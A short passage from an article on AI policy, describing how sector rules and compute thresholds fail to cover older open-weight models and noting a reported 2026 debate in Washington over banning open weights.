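Sector rules also leave out some models below the frontier. A year-old general open-weight model may fall below every computing threshold and belong to no regulated sector, and its developer may be in another country. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models for cyber risk doesn't cover open ones so far. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have come too late for models that people had already downloaded. For those, governments have to rely mostly on criminal law and on the resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend.
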